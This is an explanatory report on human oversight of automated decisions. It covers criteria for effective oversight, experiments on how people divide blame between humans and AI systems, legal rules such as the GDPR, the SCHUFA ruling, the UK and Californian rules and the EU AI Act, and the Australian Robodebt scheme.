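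Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. A car that always brakes for pedestrians could meet the tracking condition even with nobody watching the road. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it failed that condition no matter how alert the driver was.

Sterz and colleagues propose that a human supervisor's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Causal power means that she can affect the system or its results, which she can't do with a broken stop button. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the risk and what she could do about it. Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk. They regard the first three as sufficient for moral responsibility. A supervisor who meets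 those three but doesn't want to reduce the risk is therefore ineffective and can fairly be blamed. She can't fairly be blamed for ineffective oversight if she wants to reduce the risk but lacks any of the other three conditions.

Suppose that agents rewrite the software behind the bank's lending model, and that one engineer at the vendor has to approve every change. Her employer could test most of the conditions before anything went wrong:

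| Condition | Question about the engineer's job | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Does her rejection stop a change? | Have her reject some changes, and see whether they reach customers anyway |
| Epistemic access | Can she recognise a harmful change? | Plant known faults and count how many she finds at her normal pace |
| Self-control | Can she stay attentive and act on her decisions? | Compare her results early and late in the day, and under light and heavy workloads |
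| Fitting intentions | Does she want to prevent harm? | No direct test, but her employer can check what it rewards her for |
| Tracking | Does the software respond to the reasons that matter? | Forbid the use of postcodes, and see whether the agents remove them and anything that stands in for them |
| Tracing | Does anyone understand the agents and accept responsibility for them? | Ask the likely people to predict what the agents will do in new cases and to explain their own duties |

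The test with planted faults is the most informative because it measures what the supervisor can do under ordinary conditions. It has two limits, both of which Bainbridge saw in similar methods. Supervisors who meet too many artificial failures stop trusting the system, and testers can plant only faults they have thought of. The test gives the percentage of faults the supervisor finds, but somebody still has to decide whether 70% is good enough for lending software. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" because it depends on the setting.

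Intentions are the hardest to test, partly because the job can change them. If the vendor counts the changes its engineers complete, as the company that He and colleagues studied did, careful reviewing may lower her colleagues' counts or her own. Requiring her to justify her decisions could make her more attentive. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs through to avoid writing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and giving supervisors autonomy, which might improve attention and motivation but wouldn't stop someone who meant harm.

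The tests would also help decide whom to blame. If competent engineers find nearly all the planted faults of a certain kind and she misses an obvious one while watching television, she has little excuse. If they miss most of them at the pace the vendor demands, her approval is weak evidence that a change is safe. A vendor that knows this and keeps the same pace is more to blame than she is for the next fault she misses.

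## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI fail together?

Outsiders may still blame the engineer and overlook the vendor. Researchers have tested such reactions since at least 2017, mostly by describing an accident to a few hundred people and asking how much each party was to blame. In some of these experiments people blamed the human much more than the machine, and in others they shifted some of the human's blame to the AI. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things.

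None of these experiments can show who deserves blame, but they can help to predict how colleagues, newspapers and juries will treat an operator.

### When both drivers make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five experiments about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver, who steers, and a standby driver, who watches and can intervene. In some stories a human steers and a machine stands by, and in others, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the roles are reversed.

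When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the standby driver. In the first two experiments, the difference in blame was about 60 points on a 100-point scale, and it mattered little whether the standby driver was a human or a machine. But when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to swerve away, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more.

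| Experiment | People | What they read | Extra points for being human | Extra points for being the standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories, some with two human or two machine drivers | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which the car must hit one person or five | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 | −0.1 |
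| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The scores in the first three experiments also include ratings of how much each driver caused the death. The human got more blame every time, but in the largest and most representative sample the gap was less than three points (about 69 for the human and about 66 for the machine). A gap that small would probably not change many people's verdicts.

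The effect on the machine was larger. It scored 76 when it drove alone and hit the pedestrian, 60 when a human was standing by, and 49 when a human was steering. Some of that drop might come from having a second driver to blame. But in the first experiment the machine also scored 11 to 15 points lower beside a human than beside another machine, although it behaved the same way. Awad and Levine worry that if juries react this way, manufacturers will have too little reason to improve their cars, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed.

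### Drivers who could not respond in time

In those stories the standby driver did nothing, and readers could assume the driver had time to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people make allowances for a driver who was badly placed to respond. The 250 participants, all licensed drivers, read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it did not recognise and asked its driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one version Robyn had been watching the road. In the others Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

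Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame a less able driver any less. The researchers estimated that, on a 100-point scale, participants blamed the car about 65 points less than Robyn, the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Participants did not blame the car or the manufacturer more when Robyn was less able to take over. They also blamed a daydreaming Robyn about as much as one who had chosen to read.

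This experiment comes closest to testing Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because participants rated the driver's control and then gave it no weight. It is harder to say whether they were unfair to Robyn. A driver who reads the news has chosen to make herself less able to respond, much as a drunk driver has, so her low ability is a poor excuse. It is a better excuse for a driver who daydreams, since people can't stay alert for long when nothing happens. But participants gave similar reasons in both cases, and Beckers and colleagues are not sure that participants noticed the difference.

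Many participants wrote that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, or had accepted that job by choosing to drive it. The researchers had asked only how "responsible" each party was, so some participants may have been describing Robyn's duties, as the dairy managers perhaps were when they called an operator responsible for spoiled milk. About four-fifths of the participants had never or rarely driven a partly automated car. Nobody told them how hard it is to supervise one, and it is unclear whether knowing this would have changed their answers.

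### A colleague or an AI teammate

The driving experiments compare a human with a machine in the same accident. Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether people hold an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the employee works with an AI system than when they work with a colleague. They ran four experiments with 1,801 people, all about a two-member team that processes bank loans. An audit finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants don't learn which member did it. They divided responsibility between the two with a slider, where 100 meant that the employee was fully responsible.

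| Experiment | People | Whose responsibility | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, own role | 601 in both versions | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
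| 4, observer | | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The employee's score was always higher with an AI teammate, by 7 to 13 points. The effect ranged from 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment to about 0.7 in the second. People held themselves less responsible than they held others, but they also accepted more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI system. In the first experiment, they still assigned the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

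Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Most people left the slider near the middle when the teammate was human. In the serious-harm version of the second experiment, answers were about twice as spread out when the teammate was an AI, so some participants probably put most of the responsibility on the software.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people think an AI system has less freedom to choose than a colleague, so they assume the human made the real decisions. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points, which leaves more than half unexplained. Even the 5.3 may be too high, because participants rated autonomy immediately after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and may have repeated their first answer. Two other explanations did worse. One was that AI threatens employees' sense of their own worth, and the other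 was that people see less of a mind in it. The researchers did not preregister their analysis plan (publish it in advance), but the main result is a simple comparison that came out the same way four times.

The slider makes it hard to tell whether the participants were being unfair. The researchers say an even split was the right answer, since nothing in the story pointed to either teammate. But if software can't be morally responsible, as most philosophers think, half is far too much blame for the AI. The slider also left out the bank and the vendor, so someone who thought the vendor had sold a bad model could express this only by blaming the model.

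### More parties to choose from

In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (2024), Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues gave a representative sample of 1,653 Germans a story about a physician who checks a scan for breast cancer with advice from either an AI system or a colleague. Versions of the story differed in whether the advice was right and whether the physician followed it. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility separately, from 0 to 6.

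The physician scored 5.2 with an AI adviser and 5.0 with a human one. This agrees with the bank experiments about the direction of the effect but makes it look much smaller. With a single slider, people who want to take responsibility away from the AI have to give it to the employee. With separate ratings they don't, and here they mostly gave it to people further from the decision. When the physician followed wrong advice, the scores for the other parties were:

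| Party | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| The AI's developers, or the colleague's instructors | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| The hospital's management | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Krügel and colleagues also added up the scores of all the humans in each story. For wrong diagnoses, the total was 13.7 with an AI adviser and 15.8 with a human colleague, and they describe the difference as a responsibility gap. However, the story with an AI adviser has one fewer human. The physician, the management and the developers each got more responsibility than their counterparts in the other story, so it would be misleading to say that having an AI adviser reduced their responsibility. If we include the AI's score, the totals are almost equal.

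That result bears on Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone for the harm machines do and find no suitable target. The participants readily held people responsible. They also gave the AI some responsibility, especially if they believed that machines might one day become conscious. But the experiment didn't measure whether participants wanted anyone punished, and people may hold a developer responsible without wanting her punished.

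### Blame and credit for an assistant

The AI in the German study gave a diagnosis, which is a large part of a doctor's job. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested a much simpler assistant that only warns a driver, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. They asked 746 people to rate from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible for what happened.

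When the car crashed, the assistant scored 47 points higher if it was active than if it was inactive, and the driver scored 28 points lower. The active assistant took some of the blame but still scored 68 points below the driver. When the driver avoided the crash, an active assistant scored 137 points higher than an inactive one, about level with the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. If people judge lending the same way, the officer will share the credit for good decisions with the model but take most of the blame for bad ones.

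The researchers then gave 194 other people the crash story without mentioning AI. These people no longer held the warning device more responsible when it was active. The driver's score still fell by 17 points, though this effect was not reliable in the main analysis. The label "AI" therefore seems to matter, even though people in both experiments described the assistant as a tool. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to the two versions in a single experiment.

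In a 2020 experiment by Hohenstein and Jung, an AI system likewise took some of the blame that people would otherwise have received for a failed conversation between them. Elish described the reverse, where the human takes blame for the machine. The result is consistent with the driving experiments, because a person acting with an AI system can get less blame than she would have alone and still get more than the AI does.

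### Overruling the machine

A person can also get more blame when she is wrong and an AI system is right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the story mentioned no AI, 56% of the jurors sided with the patient. When an AI system had missed the bleeding too, 50% did, and when it had found the bleeding, 73% did. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 64–65% when the AI had missed it or there was no AI.

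The AI hurt the radiologist's defense when it was right but did not clearly help when it was wrong. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the difference between having no AI and having one that made the same mistake as the radiologist was small enough to be chance.

When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. Bernstein argues that people think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. That makes sense for a radiologist who contradicts the AI, but this one agreed with it, and a fallible system should be a weaker excuse for agreeing. Perhaps jurors who heard that the system seldom misses anything concluded that the bleeding was hard to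 see.

The same team found that the order of work matters. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a scan that the AI had flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. The diagnosis and the harm were the same in both versions. The jurors may have valued the independent first opinion or just the extra effort, and the experiment can't separate the two.

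Doctors also choose treatments, and the AI's advice may conflict with normal practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to a jury. In the study's scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

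| Advice and decision | Americans | Germans | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Doctors who rejected the AI's recommendation of a standard dose departed from both its advice and normal practice, and generally got the lowest ratings. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the doctor had to depart from one or the other, and participants judged the two choices about equally reasonable. The differences in ratings were modest, and every average was on the reasonable side of the scale. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had tested the same scenario on 2,000 Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), and the new American results matched theirs. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost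 half of the Americans they recruited for failing attention checks or not finishing, so the remaining sample may be more careful than a real jury.

In the German study of cancer scans, by contrast, participants gave the physician about the same responsibility for overruling correct AI advice as for following wrong advice. One reason may be that the physician's responsibility rating was already about 5 out of 6, which left little room for it to rise. Another may be that moral responsibility is different from whether a doctor should lose a lawsuit, since a physician can be fully responsible for a perfectly reasonable decision.

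Even so, the mock trials suggest that a professional who doubts an AI system has a selfish reason to follow it. If the loan officer overrides the model and is wrong, the record will show that she ignored a correct recommendation. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she has at least followed the bank's system. She might therefore defer to the model even when she notices its mistake, and more training in spotting mistakes would not fix that. Awad and Levine raise a similar worry about drivers, who might learn not to correct a car's mistake so that the blame falls on the car.

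### Different standards for people and machines

Part of the reason for these mixed results may be that people judge humans by their decisions and machines by how much they did. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, found some evidence for this. They showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which Jane and an AI system share the driving and arrive late for work. Jane knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where the traffic is bad. Partway through, the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way. The researchers predicted Jane's responsibility for the delay with the formula

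r = a + bE + cS + dES

where E is how likely she was to make the other choice, given what she knew, and S is the chance that they would then have arrived on time. The weights a, b, c and d come from fitting the formula to participants' answers. If Jane knows that a closed road blocks the AI's likely route and still lets it drive, E is high, because a sensible person would probably have taken the wheel. Like Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, the formula combines what would have made a difference with what the person knew.

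Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of Jane's responsibility, compared with 0.38 for a simpler rule based on how long she drove. For the AI, the simpler rule did better, with a correlation of 0.96. Jane's rating went up when she made a bad choice, while the AI's stayed the same.

The formula describes the average participant better than individuals. It was the best of six models for only 3 of the 50 people, while a model based on the time Jane spent driving was best for 21. Tsirtsis and colleagues also compared pairs of journeys that differed only in whether the other choice would have worked. Jane's rating was about 6 points higher when it would have, but the plausible range runs from just below zero to 14. The AI's high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because its ratings hardly varied between journeys.

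If the idea is right, it would explain why people assigned more responsibility to the warning assistant when it was active, and so much to Robyn, who was supposed to be supervising. It would also explain why acting last made no consistent difference in the driving experiments. The radiologist and the loan officer act last too, but they also have the authority to decide, and people may be responding to that authority.

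These experiments used stories or simulations, and people may judge themselves differently after a real mistake. In the bank stories, participants accepted more responsibility when they imagined an AI teammate. But the drone supervisors whom Faas and colleagues studied felt less responsible when the AI left them a single option. Douer and Meyer's decision-makers also tended to blame the automated system for bad outcomes. People may accept blame more easily for an imaginary mistake than for one they made themselves. The results may also differ because the bank experiments changed the teammate, while the drone experiment changed the number of options. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people process loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, tell them that the team had made a serious mistake, and ask them and outside observers who was responsible.

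## Rules that require a human in automated decisions

Regulators don't have to wait for a mistake and then see whom people blame. They can settle in advance who must make a decision, who must check it and who must explain it to the person affected. Several legislatures have done this for automated decisions about people. Some of their rules require human oversight directly, and others give an organisation extra duties if no human takes a real part in the decision. Many of the rules do not apply yet:

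| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | In force since May 2018 |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Significant decisions in which technology replaces human judgment | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
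| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring | Human oversight, competent staff and logs | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, the same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Human oversight, competent staff and logs | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

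An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22. The article applies if the bank's software refuses an applicant by itself. If the loan officer confirms the refusal, the bank can argue that the officer made the decision and that the applicant has none of these rights. European data protection authorities have long advised that a token human gesture is not enough, but the article doesn't specify how much the human must do. A company therefore has a legal reason to add a person to the process even if that person never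 changes a result.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that argument harder to make in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions, as the vendor did in the bank example.

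The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the German court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
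3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would face a gap in their legal protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it hadn't decided anything. The lender might owe her one, but lenders generally don't know how the score was produced.

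The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The German court seriously doubted that one did, because the German law on scoring regulated how companies use scores but not how they create them.

The ruling satisfies the word "solely" by treating the score itself as the decision, because no human was involved in producing it. The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that this brings companies that only supply scores within Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes more broadly that a human's presence doesn't matter if she follows the score almost every time.

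The ruling's scope is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave and set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The court's argument about a gap in the law also depends on the lender and the scoring company being separate. A bank that built its own model would have the information an applicant needs, so it could argue that the ruling doesn't cover its scores.

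### What counts as enough human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics such as reliability or health. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations about which cases qualify.

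The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, is more specific. It advises that the human should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
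- take account of the relevant data.

A person should be meaningfully involved in every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because the designer finishes work long before anyone's case comes up. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an automatic clock shows that an employee is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

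California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

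An earlier draft from California's privacy agency, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That was close to the SCHUFA test, but the agency left it out of the final rules.

The consequences of failing these tests also differ. In the EU, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows it if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the UK's change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A business in California will have to notify people beforehand,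 explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out.

### A clerk who agrees 99% of the time

Suppose a clerk at a letting agency decides who may rent a flat. A screening company's software scores each applicant and recommends accepting or rejecting them, and the clerk follows 99% of its recommendations. (A letting agency makes the comparison simpler than a bank would, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal rules.) Whether a human has decided depends on where the agency is and, in some places, on how the clerk works:

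| Test | She studies every file | She clicks without reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU, after SCHUFA | The score probably counts as an automated decision | The score probably counts as an automated decision |
| UK, under the ICO's draft guidance | Meaningful involvement, if she has the training and authority | Solely automated |
| California | Human involvement, if she can interpret the score and has the authority | The technology has replaced human decision-making |

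The EU result is only "probable" because the 99% figure combines acceptances and rejections. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the clerk departs from ten of its recommendations. If all ten were recommendations to reject, she accepted one in ten of the people the software would have turned away. If all ten were recommendations to accept, a bad score led to rejection every time. The CJEU was concerned with what happens after a bad score, so the screening company would have a better defence if the clerk had overridden the recommendations to reject.

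The EU test is the easiest for an outsider to apply, because a regulator needs only the scores and the outcomes. But, like Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share, it can't distinguish a clerk who simply follows the score from one who independently agrees with it. This flaw matters less here, because a rejected applicant may need to know how the screening company arrived at her score even if the clerk is careful.

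The UK and Californian tests depend on what the clerk actually does, which is more relevant to whether she is responsible but harder to prove. Her workload can be evidence. If she handles 400 files in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and it is hard to believe that she weighs all the relevant information in that time.

Neither test requires evidence that she catches mistakes. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, both tests cover causal power and much of epistemic access, but not whether she can stay attentive or has any reason to disagree with the software. A trained clerk with full authority could read every file and still accept the score because of automation bias.

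British law requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to them if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the result, even if the human never uses it.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this argument, because its duties for high-risk systems apply whether or not a human makes the final decision. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. The Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer.

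Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

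Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. In the bank example, the vendor would have to give the loan officer a usable way to reverse the model's recommendation, and the bank would have to give her the authority to use it. A quota that left her no time to read would probably conflict with the bank's duty to support her.

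Article 86 lets a person adversely affected by a significant decision ask the deployer to explain its main elements and the AI system's role in it. This right covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output, so the deployer can't avoid it by having someone confirm the result.

Almost none of this helps a rejected applicant in December 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Act's right to an explanation was not postponed, but it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed.

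Many high-risk systems will remain exempt after the new dates, because the Act's duties will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly. A single sale before the dates exempts the whole model line. A vendor could launch a lending model in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the oversight rules, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. That gives vendors a reason not to improve old models. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

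The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they have to take measures to "support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. So until December 2027, the AI Act requires a bank to offer its loan officer some help in understanding the model, but not to ensure that she is competent to oversee it.

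### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

Suppose a woman was unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly claimed benefits, then worked for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. Robodebt averaged her $26,000 income over the whole year, so she appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming to have no income. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves. Under Robodebt, software flagged them and the recipient had to prove that she owed nothing.

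The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the inquiry called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. An official who could ask for payslips and drop the case would have prevented many of the false debts, but one who had to apply income averaging to each file would have produced the same debts more slowly. Neither could have made the policy lawful, because that decision belonged to much more senior people.

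Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the design of a scheme rather than the review of individual files. These include publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, creating a body to audit automated decisions, and attaching legal advice to new budget proposals. The commission also wanted frontline staff to have better ways to tell managers about problems.

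Several investigations then looked at who was at fault. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants broke their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department, accounted for 12 of the breaches. Hers included failing to make sure anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept people from raising problems properly.

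In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* adds that she had concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful.

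The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later became prime minister. It decided he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. In Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'*, he welcomes the findings and blames the officials. His defence appeals to the epistemic condition, much as a loan officer's would if she said nobody had told her the model was biased. This excuse is weaker for someone with the power to demand better advice, unless his officials deliberately misled him.

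The people held responsible for Robodebt were therefore mostly senior officials, not the clerks whom Elish would expect to take the blame. One reason may be that no clerk had approved the debts. If the department had required someone to click "confirm" on each one, investigators would have had thousands of names to start with. The officials were held responsible mainly for misleading others or neglecting their duties, not for any particular false debt.

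Rules about human involvement might not have stopped the scheme. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates a person from one that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The averaging software ought to count as the first kind, because it used people's records to determine that they owed money, but a government could argue that it only applied a rule. A law aimed at automated judgments is also an awkward way to deal with a bad formula that officials chose themselves.

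### A check or a culprit

These rules place the legal duty on organisations, not on the clerk or loan officer. The GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. This should make it harder to turn the clerk or loan officer into a moral crumple zone, because if a regulator finds that the human check is worthless, it can pursue the organisation that set it up.

Within the bank, though, the rules may work against the loan officer. To show that human involvement is meaningful, the bank will produce documents stating that she had training, discretion and the authority to change any decision. If the refusals turn out to be discriminatory, those documents will make her look responsible. The ICO recommends keeping a record of how the human took part, but a record of only her name and a tick would mainly help the bank. A record of her quota, the time she had for each file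 and what happened when she overrode the model would show whether anyone could have done the job the bank gave her.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Clearer guidance may make them more consistent, but it won't establish that reviewers find errors. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer by requiring effective oversight, but it doesn't set a percentage of errors that an overseer must catch. Green would make an agency prove that supervision works before relying on it. A regulator could apply the same idea by asking the bank for the results of tests with planted errors, which would be harder to fake than a job description.

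The UK and Californian rules also give companies a reason to pay for a reviewer who changes nothing, because adding a qualified human frees them from duties towards the people they make decisions about. An applicant may be better off with a reviewer who really checks the decision than with the special right to contest it. But when the reviewer doesn't really check it, the applicant still loses that right unless they can show that the review was a sham. The AI Act's duties still apply when a human approves the decision, so they give companies less reason to hire someone just for show.

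### Who holds the evidence

A duty to explain a decision is of little use if the organisation that has it doesn't know how the decision was made. The SCHUFA ruling dealt with this by placing the duty on SCHUFA, the company that had calculated the score. But the ruling gave SCHUFA no knowledge of what happened inside the bank, so an applicant may still have to ask SCHUFA how it scored her and the bank what its staff did with the score.

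Trade secrecy is still an obstacle, though a smaller one than it was for OQ. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit agency, the CJEU held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used her data to reach the result. If the company claims the details are secret, it must show them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

The AI Act leaves the evidence divided between the provider, which knows how it built and tested the system, and the deployer, which knows who used it and under what conditions. The deployer must explain the decision, so a bank that bought its model would have to get part of the explanation from the vendor. The logs should help establish what the system recommended and when, but, as Ye argues, they can't show whether the person who accepted the recommendation had assessed it.

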